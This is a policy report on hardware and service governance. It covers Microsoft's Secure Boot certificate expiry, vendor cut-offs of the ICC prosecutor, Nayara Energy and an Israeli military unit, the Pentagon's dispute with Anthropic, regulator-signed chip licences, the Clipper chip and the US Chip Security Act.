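Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates had a 15-year life, and the last of them expired in October 2026, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Secure Boot Certificate Expiration 2026*.

| Purpose of the certificate | Expiry of the 2011 version | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Approving changes to the lists of allowed and forbidden code | 24 June 2026 | One new certificate |
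| Signing other companies' start-up code | 27 June 2026 | Two, with option ROMs now separate |
| Signing Windows start-up code | 19 October 2026 | One new certificate |

The expiry dates mattered less than they seem to because PCs don't enforce them. Microsoft stops using a 2011 certificate to sign anything new, but machines that trust the certificate continue to accept everything already signed with it. This prevented a worldwide outage, but it also leaves vulnerable old loaders valid until somebody revokes them.

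Microsoft started replacing its signing certificate late. Steve McIntyre's *Secure Boot and CA Rollover* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that replacement should begin halfway through a certificate's life, which would have been around 2019. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 and began signing other companies' code with them in October 2025, eight months before the old certificate expired. McIntyre works on Secure Boot for Debian, a major Linux distribution, and belongs to the shim review team.

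Some new PCs shipped without Microsoft's 2011 certificate for other companies' code before Microsoft had begun signing with the new one. In Debian's *Bug#1112197* (2025), a user reported in August that a new ASUS laptop would not start Debian with Secure Boot on because it lacked the 2011 certificate. Debian could not have fixed this by asking for a new signature, so for the laptop's owner the effect was the same as if Microsoft had refused to sign a competitor's code.

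From October, Microsoft returned two copies of each loader, one signed with the old certificate and one with the new. Pratishtha explained that Microsoft wouldn't put both signatures on one file because of concerns about testing and support. Linux developers found they could combine the signatures themselves into a single loader that worked on nearly all machines. They could do this only until the old certificate expired. In May 2026, McIntyre was surprised by how few distributors had applied.

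After McIntyre urged them to hurry, the team accepted 21 reviews by the end of June. In *It's dead, Jim!* (Steve McIntyre, 2026), posted the day after the certificate expired, he thanked Microsoft for its speed and noted that the expiry didn't seem to have caused a disaster.

Updating the machines is harder. On Windows PCs, Microsoft sends out the new certificates in stages, starting with models it is confident will accept them. Administrators have to update older servers themselves, according to Microsoft's *Windows Server Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026* (2026). Replacing the certificate that approves changes to the lists also requires each manufacturer's cooperation. In *Microsoft UEFI CA rotation*, Ubuntu asks manufacturers to sign that update with their own platform keys, but a manufacturer that has gone out of business or lost interest may never do it.

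By late October, all the 2011 certificates had expired. *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that PCs without the new ones still started but no longer received security fixes for their start-up software. Linux users may notice a problem later, when the next security flaw in the shim requires a new version. Microsoft can sign that version only with the new certificate, and machines without that certificate will reject it. A BlueField card that runs Ubuntu and trusts only the 2011 certificate would also reject it.

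### One signer for every maker's cards

Several governments might choose one organisation to sign the code that enforces approved lists on every maker's DPUs. If it used the same key for every card, it would have Microsoft's problem with the 2011 certificate, because revoking the key would stop them all. With a separate key for each maker and generation of card, it could revoke a stolen key without stopping cards that use other keys. Each card would also need at least one spare key fingerprint in its fuses from the start.

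The organisation would have to decide whether cards should enforce expiry dates. If cards ignored the dates, as PCs do, an operator could keep running an old release with a known flaw indefinitely. If cards enforced the dates, a signer as late as Microsoft could shut down every cluster on the same day. Enforcement also requires a clock that the operator can't set back. It might help to have a warning period in which a card with expired firmware keeps working but reports the problem to the regulator.

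Revocations would need trials on a small number of cards, like the ones Microsoft now runs for its certificates. They would also need a signed emergency release that restores service without removing the approved list. Someone would have to be available to issue that release at any hour, because the operator couldn't turn the check off.

The signer would also decide which companies could sell cards for large clusters. Any cardmaker, including NVIDIA, would have good reason to object if the signer were a rival. An organisation that sold no products would avoid that conflict, but it would need the money and skilled staff that Linux developers couldn't find for a shared key in 2012. Outside reviewers could do some of the work, as the shim review team does for Microsoft. A cardmaker whose code passed review but still didn't get a signature would need somewhere to appeal, which Linux distributors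 don't have.

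## Services cut off remotely by vendors and cloud operators

Microsoft can withdraw its email, storage and AI services without anyone's cooperation because they run on its own machines, whereas revoking a start-up program affects machines that other people own. In 2025, a prosecutor at an international court lost some of these services because of pressure from the US government, an Indian oil refiner because of EU sanctions, and an Israeli military unit because of a newspaper investigation. A company that sets policy for DPUs could face the same kinds of pressure.

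### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. President Trump sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, on 6 February 2025, a few months after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported that the sanctions barred US companies from providing services to Khan and that Microsoft suspended his email account.

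*Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press report, made the disconnection public on 15 May. Court staff told Quell that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Khan's bank accounts in Britain were also blocked, so the sanctions had effects beyond American companies. The date of the disconnection isn't public, but it came within about three months of the sanctions order. There is no public sign that anyone restored the account.

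Microsoft disputes part of this account. In a statement to Danish media, it said it had been in touch with the court since February, "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never suspended its services to the ICC. This denial is narrow, because the customer was the court and the person who lost access was Khan, and it doesn't establish who disconnected his account. According to Satariano and Smialek, Microsoft said it had made the decision in consultation with the court and had since changed its policies.

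In February 2026, Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court had made the decision. The MPs were sceptical, and one pointed out that Khan had no reason to give up the account voluntarily (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the court and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

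Who removed the account matters more for judging Microsoft's conduct than for judging the risk. Even if the court's own administrators removed it, they were responding to US sanctions and depended on an American supplier.

### The Indian refiner

Nayara Energy owns a refinery with about 8% of India's refining capacity. The EU imposed sanctions on the company on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, as WorldECR (2025) reported. According to Rediff (2025), Microsoft cut off Nayara's email, Teams and other services on 28 July. Nayara also complained of losing access to its own data.

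As far as is publicly known, no official ordered Microsoft to cut off Nayara's services. In a statement quoted by S&P Global, Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions. Nayara is Indian and Microsoft is American, so the EU's influence presumably came from Microsoft's large business in Europe.

Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction under India's arbitration law, arguing that Microsoft had breached their contract. The court issued notice on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services at 10:00 on Wednesday, before the hearing. The court recorded that the immediate complaint was resolved and allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred. Nayara called this a decision in its favour, but the court did not have to rule on whether EU sanctions justified the cut-off.

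Microsoft confirmed the restoration and said it was in discussions with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Microsoft doesn't appear to have disputed Nayara's account of what it had withdrawn.

The refinery reduced its operations that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The loss of email lasted only two days. If Microsoft had managed a list of servers allowed to exchange training data, a two-day cutoff could have stopped a large training run.

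### The Israeli military unit

The third cut-off followed a report in The Guardian on 6 August 2025 that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, the company's president told employees that it had disabled some of the services the unit used (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

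The legal basis was Microsoft's terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft withdrew specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company still supplies the defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. The summary does not indicate that Microsoft has restored the disabled services.

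Microsoft didn't contest the main allegation. It said it had found evidence for "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The investigators reviewed only Microsoft's business records, not the customer's files. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. A cloud operator can therefore cut off customers whose data it cannot read, but it may need information from outsiders to know when to do so.

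The cut-off probably had little effect on the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to transfer them to AWS, according to the Guardian report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions. Lawfare reports that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had anticipated the cut-off and backed up its data.

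### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense worried about a similar loss of control over Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He issued the designation on 3 March under two laws. An internal memo argued that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations.

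The two laws led to two court cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. The evidence about remote control was one-sided:

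- Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
- Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do.
- The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.
- To change the model, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

By then the government had largely abandoned its claim of backdoor access and argued that it could no longer trust the company, but Lin did not think this was enough.

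On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this required hostile intent, but the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains.

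Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deceptive means. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce contract terms the Pentagon considers too restrictive. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares her concern.

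The wording of the laws partly explains the different outcomes. The law in the California case refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, which makes it harder to apply to an open contract dispute. But the judges also differed on how far to defer to the Pentagon. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, set aside the idea of a real-time kill switch and stressed that the model was unpredictable, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. The government's lawyer pointed to the possibility of new restrictions.

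The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, even if its response is not. An army that depends on a supplier has to know what the supplier will allow next year. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who writes for a think tank close to the administration, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the Pentagon could have dealt with it by buying from another supplier, which Lin accepted it was free to do.

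On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then, so the appeals ruling stands for now, as does the contrary ruling in California.

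The majority's reasoning could create problems for a company that uses DPUs to enforce governance rules. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in a contract, whereas a DPU with an approved list would physically block traffic. If the Pentagon bought a cluster with such DPUs and found the list too restrictive, it would have a stronger argument that the supplier could "manipulate" its systems. The same worry about outside control comes up in the kill-switch debate over US chip law.

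### Promises to go to court

Cloud companies have tried to reassure foreign governments. Milward told the MPs that Microsoft had made commitments in its contracts and was willing to defend government customers in US courts "all the way to the extreme end". He said the company was also building a new governance structure to allow more scrutiny in the EU. Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, replied that the US government had more leverage over Microsoft than anybody else.

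Maynard's objection seems right, although the promise has some value. A company that has publicly promised to fight will find it more embarrassing to comply quietly, and it might win. But it must obey if it loses, and the customer could lose the service while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported that the appeals court refused in April to suspend Anthropic's designation. The court didn't rule on the designation itself until more than five months later. Milward's promise covers governments, so it wouldn't help a private company like Nayara.

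Technical measures may do more. Milward mentioned Azure Local, which can run some workloads for a time without a connection to Microsoft. Customers can also add their own encryption, which keeps data secret but doesn't keep the service running.

### Sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud is designed to keep a country's or region's data and operations under local control. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, is separate from Amazon's other data centres. A German company with staff in the EU runs it. AWS has said these staff could use a copy of the source code to maintain the services in an emergency.

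The European company could not update its Nitro cards with source code alone, because the cards normally accept only firmware that Amazon has signed. It would also need a signing key that the cards accept, equipment to build and test a release, engineers who understand the code, and the power to refuse an update from Amazon. Whether it has all of these does not seem to be public. Without a signing key, it couldn't fix new security flaws after a break with Amazon.

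Amazon's ownership of the German company is another weakness, because a US court could order Amazon to use whatever control it has over the company. A European owner with its own keys would be much better protected from US orders, but it would still have to obey European governments. Nayara lost its services because of EU sanctions.

### What a government could do through a DPU

If a company can change the rules on a DPU, any government with power over that company, at home or abroad, can force it to change them. Suppose a cloud provider maintains the list of approved servers for a licensed cluster of 500. If a government sanctions the cluster's user, the provider may remove all 500 servers from the list, even if the regulator that licensed them objects. The provider might do this without a direct order because it would rather lose one customer than risk a penalty.

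The comparison with remotely cut-off services works best for a cloud provider such as AWS. It works less well for NVIDIA, which usually has no connection to the BlueField cards it has sold. Those cards resemble Claude on the Pentagon's systems, which Anthropic influences mainly through the next version.

Withdrawing an account is also much easier to detect than changing firmware. Khan and Nayara knew at once that their email had stopped, and Nayara was in court within days. A secret change to firmware might go unnoticed for years, so nobody would challenge it in court. The Microsoft episodes are therefore good evidence that companies will refuse service under pressure, but weak evidence about whether they would secretly alter a product.

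Sanctions routinely forbid companies to serve particular people, and a company can comply by closing an account. An order to write and sign new code demands much more, and the San Bernardino iPhone case left unsettled whether such an order is legal. Changing an approved list is closer to closing an account than to writing and signing new code.

Customers also differ in how they can respond to a cutoff. The Israeli unit could copy its recordings to another cloud in days, but a company can't quickly move a training run that needs thousands of AI chips. If the company owns the building, it may swap the cards for ordinary network adapters, which would also remove the governance rule. A designer could reduce the temptation to swap them by having the cards keep their last valid list if the vendor disappears. If the cards instead needed regular permission to continue, the vendor could stop the cluster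 by not renewing it.

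## Chip licences issued by a regulator

Under offline licensing, an AI chip runs only with a current licence, a small file signed by a regulator, and stops when it has used the licence up. The regulator can withdraw permission without contacting the chip by not issuing the next licence, so the method could also stop a smuggled chip in an unknown building with no internet connection.

### The first detailed design

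Two research organisations proposed the idea in reports published in January 2024: CNAS (*Secure, Governable Chips*) and RAND, which does much of its work for the US government. Three months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) set out a minimal version that a chipmaker could add to existing chips with a firmware update.

A licence in this design contains the number of clock cycles the chip may run, the ID of the chip and an ID for the licence itself. The regulator signs the file. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which is about a week for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second. After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

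1. It looks in its storage for an unused licence. The chip's ID must match, the licence ID must be higher than any the chip has used before, and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
2. If it finds no valid licence, it reports this and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence ID in secure memory and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

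Petrie chose clock cycles because they are close to running time and every AI chip can count them. A chip may also have several clocks, and comparing them could expose tampering. The meter doesn't distinguish one kind of work from another, so it should be easier to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA put on gaming cards in 2021. NVIDIA soon accidentally removed those limits from one model in a faulty driver release. A similar firmware mistake would be serious here, because owners could keep using the faulty version on any chip whose rollback counter still allowed it.

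The licence ID prevents an owner from using a licence twice, but it doesn't show when the regulator signed the licence, so an owner could save up licences and use them after the regulator had stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, the regulator ask for attestation that the chip has used its old ones. In an alternative version, the chip generates a random number each time it starts, and the regulator signs a reply to that number. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, but the chip can't start work until the reply arrives.

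Recording which licences a chip has used is also difficult. If the record were kept in ordinary flash memory, the owner could restore an old copy and use the same licence again. Fuses would prevent this, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years with weekly licences and almost 25 years with 90-day licences.

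Owners of existing chips could refuse to install the update. Petrie suggested requiring installation by law or making it a condition of buying more chips. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that licensing could be in use within a year. Two years later, Ansari still listed licensing enforced by hardware among the mechanisms that need research and development.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

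The firmware design depends on a few security features, which an attacker with the right equipment might defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each new chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. If a block lacks permission, its function stops and the chip produces wrong results.

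An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add only about 0.5% to an H100's 80 billion transistors. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips.

Each block generates a 128-bit random number, which the chip's owner sends to the regulator or whoever else issues licences. The licence is valid only for that number. The block checks the licence's signature and adds to its allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. An old licence can't be reused because a block almost certainly never generates the same number twice. Petrie calls the chance negligible, even after trillions of licences.

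His estimate assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years, or about 3.65 trillion licences. The regulator would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second, unless one signature could cover many blocks. A service signing at that rate has to be automatic and connected almost all the time, which makes its key harder to protect than one that officials take out of a safe four times a year.

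Petrie also sketches blocks that use other methods, in case someone breaks the main one. Some rely on a secret that the regulator also holds, so the regulator would need a database of the secrets in every chip. The main design stores only a public key on the chip, so the chip holds no secret to extract.

### What a DPU could do

Both of Petrie's designs put the check in the AI chip. A DPU could run a similar check, but the licence would cover only use of the network, because a DPU can't switch off the GPUs.

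| Part of the system | Could it run on a DPU? |
|---|---|
| Carrying requests and licences | Yes |
| Checking the regulator's signature | Yes, for a licence to use the network |
| Counting data between servers | Yes, for traffic that the DPU handles |
| Counting clock cycles, arithmetic or memory transfers | No, this needs the AI chip |
| Blocking network traffic at expiry | Yes, for links that the DPU controls |
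| Halting computation at expiry | No, this needs the AI chip |

An expired network licence on a DPU would stop a training run across 500 servers. But as with any rule on a DPU, GPUs in the same rack could still work together, and the owner could replace the DPU. The owner can't replace thousands of blocks inside a GPU, so the AI chip is the better place for a rule that the owner must not be able to evade.

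A DPU might be more useful for relaying licence requests and licences. The security blocks in the 2025 design don't trust anything outside themselves, so a compromised DPU could withhold licences but couldn't forge them. A DPU could also limit where requests go and how large they are. Petrie expects each round of requests to take about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry about leaks. That worry is reasonable, since a DPU can't tell a random number from encrypted data.

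### Signing licences, firmware or device identities

A regulator that signs licences has much less power than one that signs firmware. The table shows what the holder of each key could do alone under the 2024 design.

| Key | What its holder could do | What its holder could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Licence key | Stop a chip by refusing to renew, or let a smuggled chip run | Change the chip's code, read its data or cancel a licence already on the chip |
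| Firmware key | Approve code that ignores licences, accepts another regulator's key or copies data | Install the code without access to the chip |
| Device's identity key | Pose as the chip and send false reports that it has used its licences | Sign a licence or approve firmware |

Refusing to renew a licence is also harder to hide than releasing malicious firmware, because the owner notices when the chip stops working. For a regulator that only needs to decide who may use AI chips, holding the licence key alone is the safer choice.

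In the 2024 design, the chipmaker can still override the regulator, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware and the chipmaker signs the firmware. A chipmaker under orders from its government could replace the regulator's key with a single firmware release. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, so no later update can change it, but this also means nobody can replace it if the matching private key is stolen.

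A regulator without the firmware key could still influence the firmware by refusing licences to owners who hadn't installed a particular release. CNAS counts this as a benefit because it would make owners fix security flaws. Some proposed international agreements would use licences the same way to force updates to the rules.

### How long a 90-day licence lasts

Suppose every AI chip in a cluster of 500 servers runs continuously on 90-day licences, and the operator renews at the last moment. A chip then has 0 to 90 days left when the regulator withdraws permission or when the regulator's signing service breaks down. If the service broke down just before the licences expired, a lawful user would have to stop almost at once.

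The operator will therefore want to renew early. If each licence lasts L days and the next one arrives with R days left, a chip has R days left just before a renewal and R + L just after it. So the regulator can be offline for at least R days before any lawful user has to stop, but a chip can keep running for up to R + L days after the regulator withdraws permission.

| Length of licence (L) | Days left at renewal (R) | Regulator can be offline for at least | Withdrawn permission lasts at most |
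|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0 | 0 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | 30 | 30 days | 120 days |
| 30 days | 30 | 30 days | 60 days |
| 1 day | 30 | 30 days | 31 days |
| 1 day | 3 | 3 days | 4 days |

With 90-day licences and a 30-day reserve, a regulator that bans a user would wait 75 days on average for the user's chip to stop, and 120 at worst. That could be long enough to finish a large training run. Shorter licences reduce the delay, but not below the 30-day reserve. A regulator that wants lawful users to keep their chips running through a 30-day interruption in licensing has to accept that a banned user may also continue for 30 days.

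Restarts change these figures. When a chip loses power under the 2024 design, it loses the rest of its current licence but can load a spare one from storage. Under the 2025 design, the allowance resets to zero, so a power cut during a breakdown at the regulator would stop the cluster until the regulator recovered, even if the operator had renewed the day before. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup.

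A "day" on these meters is also a day of use, not a calendar day. The 2025 meter counts operations, so a chip that is on but idle keeps its allowance. An owner who expected to lose permission could save 90 days of computing and use it six months later. CNAS mentions licences that instead expire after a fixed time. These would need a clock that the owner couldn't stop or set back.

CNAS does not want regulators to have a remote shutdown they can use at will. In an emergency, a regulator could order a cloud provider to disconnect a customer immediately. Withholding a licence renewal would matter only if the provider disobeyed or the chips were somewhere else.

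### The case for a regulator

CNAS argues that export controls are weak because officials have no reliable way to find out who has an AI chip once it has left the United States. It describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then sent them to China. With licensing, the shell company would have had to keep obtaining licences for chips it no longer had.

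To refuse licences for smuggled chips, the regulator would have to know that they had been smuggled. A licence doesn't reveal a chip's location, so CNAS suggests combining licensing with location checks, which the US Chip Security Act addresses. If both worked, the government could allow exports to countries where the risk of smuggling is now too high, and refuse licences only to the people who broke the rules. Chipmakers would gain customers, so they might support the scheme.

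In its report, RAND looked for features that could justify exempting a chip from export controls. In its version of licensing, a chip without a licence falls to 1% of its normal performance instead of halting. Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock features of their processors. RAND also found that the H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and power use. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for enforcing a licence against a determined owner, because they are accessible through the firmware and were designed for debugging.

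The CNAS report from January 2024 allows for either a regulator or the chipmaker to issue the licences. Petrie prefers a regulator because a chipmaker has a conflict of interest and might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity. The chipmaker could still deliver the licences from its own servers, which would spare the regulator most of the technical work.

O'Gara and colleagues argue more broadly in their 2025 survey that competition pushes AI companies to release models before dealing with the risks, and that a government body is freer to insist on safety. They also think licensing could help countries cooperate, since each would be more willing to accept limits if it believed the limits also applied to the others' chips.

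There is a strong argument against leaving licensing decisions to the chipmaker, because it loses money when it turns customers away. The argument for giving them to a government is weaker, because a government may want its own AI companies to win or may own the cluster in question. It would then have much the same conflict of interest as the chipmaker.

### Heim's cautions

Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher who co-wrote the RAND report, has doubts about the idea but doesn't oppose it. Ansari reports that another 2024 paper, by Heim, Girish Sastry and many colleagues, described remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven". The prototypes needed to answer this criticism still don't seem to exist. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough, and Ansari cites an estimate that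 it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

The same paper warned about giving regulators too much information about chips and too much power to restrict them. O'Gara and colleagues share this concern and say the results could include surveillance and the obstruction of lawful business.

According to Heim's work on cloud companies, checking customers' work in detail still requires access to their code or data. Even with a perfect licensing system, a regulator deciding whether to renew a licence would therefore often have little evidence beyond the applicant's own account.

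### Political misuse, theft and mission creep

A government could refuse to renew a company's licences because the company had criticised it, or stop a foreign country's chips during a trade dispute. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, because many states would not accept one party having such leverage. A right of appeal would help only if the courts were quick. Anthropic waited more than six months for the appeals court's ruling on its designation as a supply-chain risk, by which time a 90-day licence would have run out.

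The usual safeguard is to have several parties issue licences together. CNAS suggests these could include both governments and companies. How well this works depends on how many must agree. If a licence needs signatures from k of n parties, n − k + 1 refusals block it. With five parties, three must refuse to stop a chip if k = 3, but any one can stop every chip if k = 5. Requiring all five signatures therefore makes political misuse easier than under a fairly independent single regulator.

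The same arrangement also protects against theft, but here a higher k is safer. A thief with the only licence key could produce unlimited licences that chips would accept as genuine. With five keys, the thief would need to steal all of them if k = 5, but any one would be enough if k = 1. Requiring about half the signatures, or the two thirds that Petrie mentions, is a compromise between the two risks.

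Petrie's 2025 paper also recommends that regulators keep the keys in certified security hardware and use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't unlock all of them. Regulators also need backups in several places, because if someone destroyed every copy of a key, the chips that depended on it would stop permanently. Each backup is another copy to guard, though, so adding backups makes theft a little easier.

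Mission creep may be harder to prevent. A government might introduce licences to stop smuggling and later use them to decide which AI models people may train. Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only particular models or approved workloads, and that the security blocks could log what a chip has done. This may please supporters of stricter AI rules but not chip buyers who agreed to an anti-smuggling measure.

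CNAS would limit the scheme mainly to AI chips for data centres and exempt most consumer hardware. O'Gara and colleagues want rules on who may see information from the chips and what they may do with it. It would also help to fix in the circuit what a licence can contain, since a chip that can read only an allowance and a random number can't enforce a list of approved models. The firmware version lacks this protection because another update could add new conditions. With either version, a regulator could make an owner answer questions about its models before renewing its licence, unless the law that created the regulator forbids this.

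### The Clipper chip

The United States has tried before to give government agencies keys to commercial hardware. On 16 April 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while giving police a way to listen. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* treats the announcement as the true start of a long political fight over public access to strong encryption. CNAS cites Clipper as an example of what chip governance should avoid.

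Every Clipper chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy in two parts. The Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division held one part, and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology held the other. According to Crypto Museum, an investigator had to obtain both parts and combine them with XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ.

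Each of these parts was as long as the whole key, although people usually call them halves. If the bits of one part are random, every possible key remains equally likely to someone who has only that part. A dishonest official at the Treasury would therefore have learned nothing about a key without help from Commerce. In the terms used for licences, k and n were both 2. The agencies were supposed to release their parts only for a court order, as *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes.

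The Clipper planners expected privacy advocates to object and tried to win them over. BRG's *Nervous System* explains that they offered a split key and stronger encryption than anything on the market. Blaze, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, adds that manufacturers could export Clipper products freely while the government restricted exports of other strong encryption. Supporters of chip licences offer chipmakers a similar bargain.

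The inducements didn't work. Privacy advocates objected to the government having the keys at all, and splitting them between two departments did little to reassure people who distrusted the administration that ran both. The National Security Agency had designed the encryption method and initially kept it secret, so outside researchers couldn't examine it in the usual way. Blaze also showed in 1994 that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

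Companies didn't want to build Clipper into their products, and few people wanted to buy it. According to HCW's *Clipper Chip*, the only product that used it was an AT&T telephone device, and its few thousand units went to US government agencies. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996.

A licence key is less intrusive than the Clipper keys because it can stop a chip but can't decrypt anything. However, Clipper was voluntary, so anyone who disliked it could use other encryption. If the law required licences on all American AI chips, customers in the United States would have little choice. Foreign customers could buy Chinese chips instead, and they would have more reason to do so if the US government issued every licence.

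## The US Chip Security Act: location checks ordered by law

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require checks on whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden countries. The Department of Commerce would decide which checks were acceptable and punish violations, but chipmakers would keep their signing keys, and a smuggled chip would keep working. The bill would therefore give the government much less power than a licence that can stop a chip from working.

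Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026 by a vote of 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A week before the vote, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

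In June, Huizenga (2026) offered another version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* as an addition to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to add the Act and two other chip bills. As of 4 December, the Act was not yet law and congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill, so the wording could still change.

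### What counts as a check

The June text accepts four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer has permission to use the chips
- periodic statements by a company that it can account for all its chips, if the company is American, belongs to an American company, or is one that Commerce considers reliable
- location pings, in which a trusted "landmark" server measures how long a chip takes to answer
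- any other method that Commerce believes can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill's "attestations" are promises by a company, not signed reports from a device. An American company that makes an attestation must also show that it has continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal.

Commerce chooses among the four, and the exporter can choose only if Commerce allows it. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept regular statements from a large American cloud provider but require pings from a new buyer in Malaysia.

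Rehman (2026), a blogger, writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text also has about four options. Rehman objects that audits only have to be "periodic", which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. This is a good point, since a fixed timetable would help smugglers like the one in the CNAS example, who installed chips only to fool inspectors.

### Deadlines and reports

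The bill's deadlines have become longer and its duties weaker since the first version. The periods below run from the day the bill becomes law, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, but Commerce can leave out the reporting duty |
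| First study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
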